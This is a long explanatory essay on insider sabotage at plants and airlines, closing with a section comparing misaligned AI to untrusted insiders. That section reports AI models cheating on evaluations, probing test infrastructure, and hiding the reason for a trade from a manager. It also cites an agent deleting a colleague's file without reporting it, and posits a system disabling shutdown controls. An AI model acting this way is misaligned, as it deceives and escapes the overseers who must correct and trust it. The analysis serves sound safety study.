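| Mix-up | A worker meant to connect nitrogen to the tank and connected water | Error | The two lines had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes |

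The washing theory is the official Indian explanation, from the government's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research. The sabotage theory comes from Union Carbide's consultants. Kalelkar (1988) presented it to a conference of chemical engineers in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*. Its supporters point to disgruntled employees, a missing pressure gauge, a water hose left running, signs that someone altered the log sheets, and a commotion during a tea break.

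Most of this evidence does not distinguish sabotage from a mix-up. A worker who connected the wrong hose by mistake could also have left it running, and colleagues might have altered the logs to protect him or themselves. Union Carbide's side replies that nobody could confuse lines that look so different. Macleod answers that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars, despite similar precautions. The disgruntled employees are the only evidence of motive, and grievances are common in a plant that is losing money and cutting staff.

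The washing theory also has weaknesses, but its supporters can answer some objections. For example, they can argue that the reaction was hot and violent enough to have cleared the pipe, or that the water could have leaked out through faulty joints. Macleod thinks it is now too late to be sure of the cause, because nobody carried out a thorough independent investigation while the evidence was fresh.

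The reasons the leak was so deadly are much clearer. The tank was over 80% full, although its designers intended it to stay below 50%. To save money, managers had shut down the refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction. The scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was off, and the flare that should have burned it was disconnected. The factory had no alarm or emergency plan for people living outside it. Macleod concludes that working safety systems could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, however the water got in.

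Union Carbide had an obvious interest in the sabotage theory. In 1985 it argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts, which would have made the cuts at the plant largely irrelevant. That defence is weak even if an employee did connect the hose, because refrigeration cools a tank the same way whether the water came from a saboteur or a careless cleaner.

India's government had an interest in blaming Union Carbide. It was suing the company on the victims' behalf, and negligence made a better case for compensation than an unforeseeable crime. The government also had its own failings to play down. Government-controlled banks were among the subsidiary's shareholders, and slums had grown up around the factory on land zoned for industry. The workers on shift had reason to reject a theory that made one of them responsible for thousands of deaths.

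The courts have not settled the dispute. In 1989 Union Carbide paid $470 million in an out-of-court settlement. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence. One had already died, and the other seven received two-year sentences and were released on bail to appeal. According to BTW Media, the trial court accepted the washing theory, but the case was about the executives' negligence, not sabotage.

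Journal of Petroleum Technology presents the question as "Operator Error or Sabotage?", which leaves out the possibility that no single person's act let the water in. Bhopal belongs on a list of industrial sabotage only as a disputed case. If an employee did add the water, he may only have wanted to spoil the tank's contents and cost the company money. That would still be sabotage, but he would not have intended anything like the result.

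### Rumours about SL-1

SL-1 was a small experimental reactor that the US Army operated in Idaho. It exploded on 3 January 1961, killing the three men who were reassembling parts of it after a shutdown. Investigators found that someone had lifted the central control rod by hand, much further than the job required. The reactor's design allowed that one movement to set off a runaway reaction.

The investigators could not establish why the operator had lifted the control rod so far. A rumour later spread that one of the men had caused the explosion deliberately because of trouble in his private life. If this were true, SL-1 would be the closest industrial parallel to Germanwings. But the rumour depends on gossip, and the reactor's rods had a history of sticking, so someone could have pulled hard on a jammed rod and lifted it too far when it came free. As with EgyptAir 990, the physical evidence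 shows what moved but not why, and SL-1 had no voice recorder.

### What the cases have in common

Bunn and Sagan looked at insider cases from nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, banks, casinos and other organisations. They argue that managers believe their staff are loyal, so they underestimate the threat from insiders and direct security at outsiders. At Koeberg, for example, the contractor ran no background check on the draftsman, although one would have revealed that he opposed nuclear power and had deserted from the army.

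They also find that colleagues often notice warning signs and do nothing. They cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% of whom had already worried supervisors or coworkers by their behaviour. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with an employer. The Maroochy supervisor had two such setbacks within about a month.

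As with illness or debt among pilots, these warning signs are far more common than the act itself. Suppose that 1 worker in 100,000 becomes a saboteur and that 5% of all workers cause some concern (both figures are invented). Even if 97% of saboteurs come from that 5%, the chance that a worrying employee is a saboteur is

0.97 × 0.00001 / 0.05 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000.

Knowledge of the system is more consistent across these cases. Witnesses at the Maroochy trial said the intruder probably knew the control system better than the council's technical staff did. The Koeberg bomber had the building plans, and the Los Angeles driver did what his job had trained him to do, except that he did not stop.

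### Why have so few people died?

This may be partly because industrial saboteurs rarely want to kill. The Koeberg bomber chose a time when the plant would be empty, the Surry employees said they wanted publicity for their safety concerns, and the Maroochy supervisor apparently wanted revenge on two organisations. Bunn and Sagan mention an employee who allegedly put a virus into the computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, hoping for a reward for exposing poor security. A suicidal plant worker also has much less reason to destroy the plant than a suicidal pilot has to destroy the aircraft.

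However, harmless motives are not much protection. Bunn and Sagan discuss a case from outside industry, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. They think the sender was probably an army scientist who wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and may not have meant to make anyone ill. Someone who handles a dangerous substance to make a point can misjudge how far the harm will spread.

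Barriers also help keep sabotage from causing a disaster. At Doel, the reactor shut down automatically. At Surry, inspectors found the tampering before the fuel went into the reactor. A pilot alone in a cockpit can crash an airliner within minutes, whereas a saboteur at a well-run plant usually has to defeat several independent systems, some of them automatic. Bhopal shows what can happen without those systems, whether the water got in through sabotage or by accident.

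It is hard to say how much the barriers have helped prevent disasters, because the known saboteurs rarely tested them. The Koeberg reactors were not running, and the bombs could not reach the fuel. Nobody at Surry tried to cause a meltdown. The same barriers might not stop someone who wanted to cause a disaster.

The difficulty of the act is probably another obstacle. Large plants divide knowledge and access among many people, so one person may know how to wreck a turbine but not how to release anything that would kill people outside the plant. A group of insiders would have fewer gaps in its knowledge. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which about 10% of the crimes involved more than one insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts, however, none rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

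Under-reporting explains little of the low death toll, because companies could not hide thousands of deaths the way they can hide a damaged pump. They can still mistake sabotage for an accident or a fault. At Maroochy, engineers initially blamed installation errors and took weeks to confirm that a person was causing the faults. If a saboteur died in an explosion that also destroyed the evidence, investigators might well record an accident.

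### Why there is no reliable rate per plant-year

An old NRC study, cited by Bunn and Sagan, comes closest to providing a rate. It counted 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 American reactors and reactor construction sites from 1974 to 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. The United States had about 60 power reactors running in an average year of that period, or about 420 reactor-years in total. That works out to about 0.08 acts per reactor-year, or one every 13 reactor-years.

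That figure is only an illustration. The 32 acts include some at construction sites, which the 420 reactor-years leave out. Some of the acts may have been accidents or the work of outsiders. The figure also includes acts that caused any damage, however minor, so it doesn't show how often sabotage causes a disaster.

For disasters, the count is zero. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years without a confirmed case of sabotage that damaged a reactor core. By the Poisson formula used earlier for air crashes, a rate of λ per reactor-year gives a chance of e^(−λN) of seeing none in N reactor-years. This falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well is

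λ = 3 / 20,000 = 0.00015

or one case in about 6,700 reactor-years. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, which is about 500 times lower than the rate for possible tampering but higher than many plants' own estimates for core damage from all accidental causes combined. Decades without a disaster therefore do not show that the risk from sabotage is small compared with the risk from accidents.

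Better reporting would narrow the range for minor acts. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents, which organisations tend to keep secret. The 2012 case at San Onofre in California, where someone apparently tampered with an emergency generator, became public because the company reported it to the NRC.

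Other industries lack even a usable count of plant-years. The cases here come from a railway, a sewage system, a chemical works and several nuclear sites, and a locomotive-year is not comparable to a reactor-year. Even the number of chemical plants in the world depends on how small a plant one includes. Accident databases that have a code for malicious acts do not separate employees from intruders. The death toll depends mostly on whether the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands, was sabotage, which is disputed. The other confirmed and suspected cases described here killed at most three people, all at SL-1.

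## Which safeguards work against a trusted operator?

Safeguards are most useful against a trusted operator when that operator cannot defeat them alone. A single operator can defeat many existing safeguards because their designers were guarding against equipment faults, honest mistakes or intruders. Sabotage is also so rare that it is hard to tell which safeguards work. The evidence for most of them is reasoning and a handful of thwarted attempts.

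### When one person can defeat every barrier

Engineers usually make a hazardous system safer by adding barriers. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in a million times:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

As in nuclear risk assessments, multiplying the failure probabilities of separate barriers works only when the faults are unrelated. An operator who has deliberately defeated one barrier will probably go on to defeat the next, so the chance that the second fails too may be close to 1.

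Even a few such operators can cause most of the failures. Suppose that once in every 100,000 times the barriers are needed, an operator sabotages both (an invented figure). Both barriers then fail about 11 times in a million, once by accident and 10 times through sabotage. Adding a third barrier of the same quality would make it a thousand times rarer for all the barriers to fail by accident. But if the operator can defeat that one too, the total falls only from 11 in a million to about 10. Lowering it further requires a barrier the operator cannot defeat, or fewer operators who want to do harm.

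### More guards, more insiders

After the September 2001 attacks, American nuclear plants came under pressure to hire more guards. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the plants less secure, for three reasons that Norman (2004) summarises in *With safety and security, more can be less*. A single cause can disable all the backups at once, as when damage to one part of a DC-10's fuselage cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People also check less carefully when they know others are checking, and they take more risks when they feel protected.

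A disloyal guard can defeat several defences at once in the same way. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. If each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disloyal (another invented figure), the chance that a force includes at least one disloyal guard is about 1 in 2,000 for a force of five and about 1 in 500 for a force of 20.

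Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also has enough people to require two of them for every critical task, as is routine with nuclear weapons. A saboteur then needs an accomplice. There are 190 possible pairs among 20 guards, so if their loyalties are independent, the chance that the force contains two disloyal guards is about

190 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 530,000

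Adding more people can fail as a safeguard if they do not act independently. In 1984, officials added guards to protect the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, after death threats. In a panel discussion published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that the new guards included a cousin of her favourite bodyguard, and that the two men arranged to serve together before they shot her. Outsiders can also coerce two people who never conspired. In 2004, thieves robbed a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families.

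No public data exist on how strong Sagan's effects are, and small changes in the assumptions change whether extra guards help. In one of his examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. If each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, as Bunn assumes, six guards acting independently would have about a 91% chance of stopping an attack. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can show only that extra guards could backfire, not that they do at real plants. Bunn suggests collecting evidence from exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards.

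### The cockpit door

Reinforced cockpit doors have a good record against hijackers. Kammueller and Kerber (2016), in *Investigating airplane safety and security against insider threats using logical modeling*, count 14 hijackings in the 14 years after airlines introduced the doors. Only one, the Germanwings crash, killed anyone, though their count leaves out LAM 470. The doors may not be the only reason, because airport security also became stricter and passengers became more willing to fight back. Even without the doors, Western countries had no hijacking with major loss of life between the 1970s and September 2001.

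The designers of the cockpit door let a pilot inside refuse entry even when the cabin crew enters the emergency code. This was a sensible defense against hijackers, who could otherwise force a flight attendant to enter the code, but it also lets a pilot lock out the rest of the crew.

A locked cockpit door helps only if the dangerous person is outside it. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent, left the cockpit and tried to get back in. The first officer kept him out, passengers restrained him, and an off-duty captain helped land the aircraft. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight locked his captain out and flew to Switzerland to seek asylum. Nobody was hurt, but he showed, a year before the Germanwings crash, that one pilot could use the door to keep control of an airliner.

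The BEA considered several changes, such as a fingerprint reader or a key that a pilot takes along when leaving the cockpit. Either would let the pilot outside overrule the one inside, but a hijacker could try to exploit it. Another option is to move the cockpit door behind the front lavatory, so that pilots can use it without leaving the protected area. Passengers would lose that lavatory. A German government task force suggested studying such layouts for future aircraft.

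The BEA recommended no change to the cockpit door because it considered hijacking the greater threat. Hijackers have killed few people on airliners since 2001, but the door may be the reason, so that record doesn't establish whether the BEA was right.

### Two people in the cockpit

Most airlines changed their procedures instead of their doors. American rules already required another crew member to stay in the cockpit whenever a pilot left. On 26 March 2015, two days after the Germanwings crash, Lufthansa's chief executive saw no reason to copy them. According to AIN's *EASA changes position minimum cockpit occupancy* (2015), the company reversed its position the next day, shortly before EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended the two-person rule to all European airlines. Kammueller and Kerber point out that many airlines adopted the rule within days without discussing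 possible drawbacks.

A flight attendant in the cockpit cannot fly the aircraft but can open the door for the other pilot. The BEA also thinks that having another person there might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in people about to attempt suicide. Investigators know who was in the cockpit at the start of five confirmed or suspected deliberate airline crashes. One pilot was alone on LAM 470, EgyptAir 990 and Germanwings 9525. Both pilots were present on Japan Air Lines 350 and a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994. Requiring a second person in the cockpit might therefore have helped in three of the five cases, unless the pilot had found another opportunity.

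Critics argue that the rule creates new risks:

- According to Travel Market Report's *Germany Erases Two Person Cockpit Requirement*, German airlines complained that it made the door open often and at predictable moments, which could help a hijacker. It also kept a crew member away from passengers who might need help.
- Australia's regulator worried that the second person might distract the pilot or touch a switch by accident, as AirlineRatings' *Australia eases Germanwings two-person cockpit rule* reports.
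- By Sagan's logic, the rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, and any of them could be dangerous.

The risk from having cabin crew in the cockpit seems small so far. In July 2015 an EASA task force knew of no incident they had caused there, although airlines in many countries had used the procedure for years.

EASA surveyed people online to find out whether the two-person cockpit rule worked (*Summary of survey results*, 2016). In August 2016 it let each airline decide whether to keep the rule. OPSGROUP (2016), an information service for flight crews and operators, called the new guidance "kind of loose" and noted that the spare seat for the attendant is awkward to unfold on many aircraft. German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Their association said an evaluation showed that it "does not increase security", according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit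 rule* (2017).

After two years of flying, the airlines' evaluation could show that the rule was inconvenient and perhaps that it created some risks, but not that it failed to prevent deliberate crashes. At about one confirmed or suspected deliberate crash per 140 million flights, we would expect three in 420 million flights, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or 5%. Even if every airline in the world used the rule and it prevented every deliberate crash, it would take about 12 years at 35 million flights a year to collect that much evidence.

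EASA's *SIB 2016-09R1* has since reinstated the recommendation that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. Having two people there also protects against ordinary illness. In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the lavatory, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control.

### When other people on board intervened

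How much a second person helps depends on whether they can stop a pilot who is already acting. On Japan Air Lines flight 350, in February 1982, the captain pushed the nose down shortly before landing in Tokyo. The co-pilot pulled back but could not raise the nose, because the captain was pushing with both hands. The aircraft hit the water 510 metres short of the runway, killing 24 of the 174 people on board. The co-pilot's resistance may have saved lives, but the dive also began only about 50 metres up, which left the aircraft little height to gain speed. On the Royal Air Maroc flight, the co-pilot could not counter the captain's actions either, and all 44 people on board died.

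People have had more success stopping an attacker who was not at the controls. In April 1994 an off-duty flight engineer travelling on FedEx flight 705, a cargo flight from Memphis, attacked its three crew members. He planned to crash the aircraft so that his family could collect insurance money. The crew were badly injured but overpowered him and landed back in Memphis. The attacker received a life sentence. This was attempted sabotage by an insider, although he was not operating that flight.

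On Alaska Airlines flight 2059, in October 2023, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat grabbed the handles used to cut off fuel to the engines in a fire. The two pilots on duty stopped him and diverted to Portland, and nobody was hurt. He later said he had barely slept for two days, had taken psychedelic mushrooms and had thought he was dreaming. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to interfering with a flight crew and was sentenced to time served. If he really thought he was dreaming, he may not have intended harm and the case may not count as sabotage, but having other pilots in the cockpit protected the passengers whatever his intent.

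Colleagues cope well with visible illness. The BEA lists four flights since 1996, including the JetBlue one, on which a pilot showed signs of mental disturbance and the remaining pilot landed safely. A planned act gives colleagues less warning. These cases can't give a success rate for intervention, because nobody records the attempts a pilot gives up when a colleague stays in the cockpit.

### Why screening all pilots would flag the wrong people

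An alternative is to identify dangerous pilots before they fly, but this is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose that one in a group of 100,000 pilots will try to crash an aircraft, and that a psychiatric test detects 90% of such pilots and correctly clears 99% of the others. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the test's accuracy.

- Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- Expected false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

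The test therefore flags about 1,000 pilots, and each has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the dangerous one. Even if the test cleared 99.9% of harmless pilots, it would still raise about 100 false alarms. The airline would have to ground every flagged pilot or ignore a warning that is almost always wrong.

Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots because they expected healthy pilots to lose long periods of work while waiting for pointless checks. Testing would also miss pilots who were between episodes of illness.

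Testing a smaller group with a higher risk would work better. If the one dangerous pilot belonged to a group of 2,000 with a history of mental illness, the same test would raise about 20 false alarms instead of 1,000. The BEA recommended that examiners set conditions for follow-up, such as regular psychiatric assessments, whenever they certify a pilot with such a history. This would have covered the Germanwings co-pilot, whose examiners knew about his earlier depression. But it would miss pilots who conceal their history, and stricter follow-up gives pilots another reason to conceal it.

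Revoking an unfit pilot's licence must go together with removing the pilot's access to aircraft. In October 1999 an Air Botswana pilot who had lost his licence on medical grounds took an empty airliner and crashed it at Gaborone airport, killing himself.

### Making it safer to admit illness

The reforms after Germanwings relied more on persuading pilots to report illness themselves. In a peer support programme, pilots can talk in confidence to trained colleagues, who help them find treatment and, if possible, return to flying. The BEA recommended these programmes along with better protection against loss of income and clear rules for flying on antidepressants. It wanted authorities to adopt all its recommendations together.

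The reasoning behind peer support is sound, because the Germanwings co-pilot's doctors knew in time that he was ill, while his employer did not. But there is little evidence that peer support prevents deliberate crashes. Germanwings pilots already had access to peer support programmes, and the BEA found no record that the co-pilot had used one. The programmes keep few written records because pilots would not trust them otherwise, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure how well they work.

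The case for supervised treatment is somewhat stronger. The BEA cites studies that found that letting pilots fly on approved antidepressants, under close medical supervision, benefits flight safety. Many of the pilots who called the American advice line in the 1990s planned to fly with untreated depression, and supervised treatment gives such pilots a legal alternative. But this evidence is about managing depression, and very few depressed pilots would ever crash an aircraft on purpose.

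Since February 2021, European rules have required airlines to give their pilots access to a support programme and to make sure that new pilots pass a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers. An assessment at the start of a career can help airlines select pilots, but it cannot predict an illness that begins years later.

The United States has moved towards making it easier for pilots to disclose mental health problems. The FAA has let some pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants since 2010 and has gradually approved more drugs. After the Alaska Airlines incident, it set up an advisory committee, which in April 2024 recommended wider peer support and a way for pilots to disclose these problems without punishment. In September 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to act on such recommendations.

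### Interlocks at nuclear plants

Designers of industrial plants can limit what operators are able to do. After Chernobyl, INSAG-1 advised that reactor designs should resist "deliberate violation of safety procedure". One way to do this is with an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. At the 1986 Vienna meeting, a British delegate described interlocks that shut the reactor down if operators tried to switch off important safety systems.

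An interlock that shuts down the reactor when someone bypasses a safety system is particularly effective against violations. Someone who bypasses the system to finish a test gains nothing, because the shutdown ends the test. A saboteur, however, might be content with an expensive shutdown, like the one at Doel, or might attack the interlock itself.

Interlocks have two limits. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. An interlock that often interrupts legitimate work may therefore encourage the violations it is meant to prevent. An automatic shutdown also has to leave the plant in a safe state. At Chernobyl it might not have, because inserting the control rods could raise the power.

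An aircraft cannot be safely shut down in flight. Software could in principle refuse a pilot's command to descend into a mountain, but software with that authority could also overrule a pilot who is right. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Taking control away from operators reduces the danger from a malicious operator but increases the danger from a faulty machine.

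US regulators also asked whether American operators might behave like the Chernobyl crew. The NRC's *Task CH1* records that the commission believed violations of procedure were infrequent and rarely deliberate, but conceded that their extent and consequences were "basically unknown". The cockpit audits show that such a belief can be badly wrong. NRC staff planned to search incident reports for violations, starting with those linked to emergency shutdowns. This would have missed most violations that caused no harm, as accident studies in aviation do.

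The staff also proposed better warnings when a safety system was out of service. These were meant to stop operators from bypassing a system by accident, but the Chernobyl crew had disconnected their emergency cooling on purpose. In 2011 the NRC dropped most of these items from its generic safety issues programme because it considered them licensing matters. It had separately concluded that American plants were adequately protected against careless attitudes, citing better training, accreditation and inspections. Those measures may well help, but they do not show how often operators knowingly break the rules.

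## Does harm from a misaligned AI system count as an accident?

Harm from a misaligned AI system is an accident when judged by what its designers wanted, but some of it looks more like a violation or sabotage when judged by what the system was trying to do. AI researchers have used both standards, so they can agree on what a system did and still classify it differently. Aviation bodies similarly disagree over whether a deliberate crash is an accident.

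### From accidents to misalignment

The older usage comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely cited research agenda. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. "Unintended" here means not intended by the system's human designers.

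"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover a mess with something it cannot see through. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the formal objective while defeating its purpose. It is also an accident in this sense if the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket, although in that case the robot is ignorant of the danger rather than exploiting its reward.

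By the same reasoning, the Germanwings crash would count as an accident because the airline wanted the co-pilot to land in Düsseldorf. The definition suits engineers looking for a design fault to fix, but it does not distinguish a system that makes a mistake from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

Google DeepMind researchers later made that distinction. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

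- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
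- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper separates mistakes from misalignment because they call for different defenses. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes, because nobody is trying to defeat these measures. Shah and colleagues recommend guarding against misalignment by treating the system as an untrusted insider. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope.

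"Knowingly" is broader here than in everyday speech. It covers a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct, and also a sincere belief, learned in training, that its developers are wrong and that a harmful action is good. The areas can also overlap. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself, the case would involve both misalignment and misuse.

### Recording intent separately

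Another approach is to record who caused a harm separately from whether they intended it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) does this in a database led by researchers at MIT. The 2026 version contains 1,725 risks taken from 74 documents. For each risk, coders record whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They count a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. About 86% of the risks had enough information to code.

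This scheme can classify intentional harm by an AI system, which some others cannot. *Astra* (2026) also considers the responsible party, intent and timing, but it assigns design failures to the AI system and intentional harm to the human user. It has no obvious category for an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers.

However, an outcome can be expected without being part of the plan. In Carlsmith's example, a grid controller supplies only town A in a storm. If the controller predicted the blackout in town B, the repository would classify the blackout as intentional, even though the plan does not depend on it. Its "intentional" category therefore includes both sabotage and harm that a system predicted and disregarded.

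The table applies each scheme to four cases. The third case is invented.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grid agent overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance | Accident | Mistake | AI, unintentional | Error |
| A cleaning robot covers a mess to earn its reward | Accident | Misalignment, if it knows the designers want the mess gone | AI, intentional if it expects the mess to remain | Violation, if it knows the designers want the mess gone |
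| A system disables its operators' shutdown controls so that it can keep pursuing its goal | Accident | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Sabotage |
| A hacker uses a system to attack a power station | Not an accident | Misuse | Human, intentional | Attack by an outsider |

Even the newer term "misalignment" does not distinguish violations from sabotage. A robot that hides a mess and a system that locks out its operators are both called misaligned because both knowingly act against their developers' intent.

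### AI systems as insiders

Some security specialists now apply their long experience with trusted people who turn on their organisations to AI. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful behaviour betrays the trust placed in them. They argue that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". This is narrower than the usual definition, which also covers loyal staff.

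They propose describing human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including how deliberately the insider acts, whether an outsider is directing them, how well they hide the act, when their tendency to do harm developed and how much access they have. In a language model, apparent intention could come from its design or instructions, be implicit in a goal someone has set, or emerge without anyone having specified it.

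One of their examples is an experiment in which a language model acted as a stock trader. It received an inside tip and traded on it, although it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The model fits the proposed characteristics of an insider in that it acted covertly and used access it legitimately had. It is harder to say whether it acted deliberately.

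Checks on a job applicant's debts or criminal record have no direct equivalent for AI. But Martin and Mercer point out that testers can run huge numbers of automated tests on a language model. Airlines can't do that with a pilot, so rare behaviour is easier to observe in an AI system, provided the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the US government. AI models now run on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. American insider-risk policy covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so officials could treat an AI model as an insider risk without deciding whether it intends anything. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", which may leave AI models outside the programmes that monitor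 staff.

The rules do have a gap, but Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that from human staff. Their human cases are actual leaks and espionage, while most of their AI evidence comes from experiments in which models blackmailed people, tampered with work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that such results do not show how models will behave once deployed.

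They also define "sabotage" more broadly than usual, as an AI model's attempt to use its position in an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with a task, research or a system. An agent that altered a test in order to pass it would qualify even if damage was not its goal. A count of AI sabotage using this definition would therefore include many acts that would be violations rather than sabotage if a person committed them.

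### Does a trained system intend anything?

Some researchers think there is no need to discuss intent, because training explains the behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking this way. Developers reward a model for succeeding at training tasks, and if a task has a loophole, the model may learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward. On this view, developers can fix the problem by improving the task, without asking whether the model intended the result.

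Martin and Mercer make a similar case, despite putting intentionality first in their list. They argue that language models have no consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense, so a misleading answer is not evidence of deceitful intent. An ambiguous prompt or a pattern in the training data may produce what looks like calculated deceit. On this view, the stock-trading model pursued its stated goal of making money and missed that it is best to do what management says, which is obvious to most people.

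This is a good reason not to attribute resentment or malice to a model. But a behaviour produced by training can still serve a goal. Pilots' skills also come from training, and pilots still have aims on a particular flight. Whether the system adapts when circumstances change matters more for predicting harm. A fixed bad habit should disappear when engineers close the loophole, whereas a system pursuing a goal may look for another way to reach it.

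*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Searching the web for answers made up a smaller share of the remaining cheating, and probing the test's own infrastructure made up a larger share. The models may have been working around the instructions, or the instructions may have mostly stopped web searches and left other kinds of cheating unchanged.

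There is also evidence that models can recognise a rule and break it anyway. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

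The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Martin and Mercer's explanation, that a model misses an implication obvious to people, does not fit these cases well. However, a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its behaviour. When models were asked about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, which could mean either that they were hiding it or that they did not regard it as cheating.

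### How often do AI agents cheat?

The newest comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

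| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

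The test records what an agent did, but not what it knew. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The closest human equivalent is a violation if the agent knew that the team needed the file, or an error if it assumed the file was abandoned. The share of runs with a knowing violation may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

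We also can't compare these percentages directly with the 40% to 50% of flights on which cockpit observers record a violation, because the observers watch normal work, while Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios. A model's score depends partly on how often the scenarios give it a chance to cheat, so 62.8% is not the rate at which the model cheats in everyday use.

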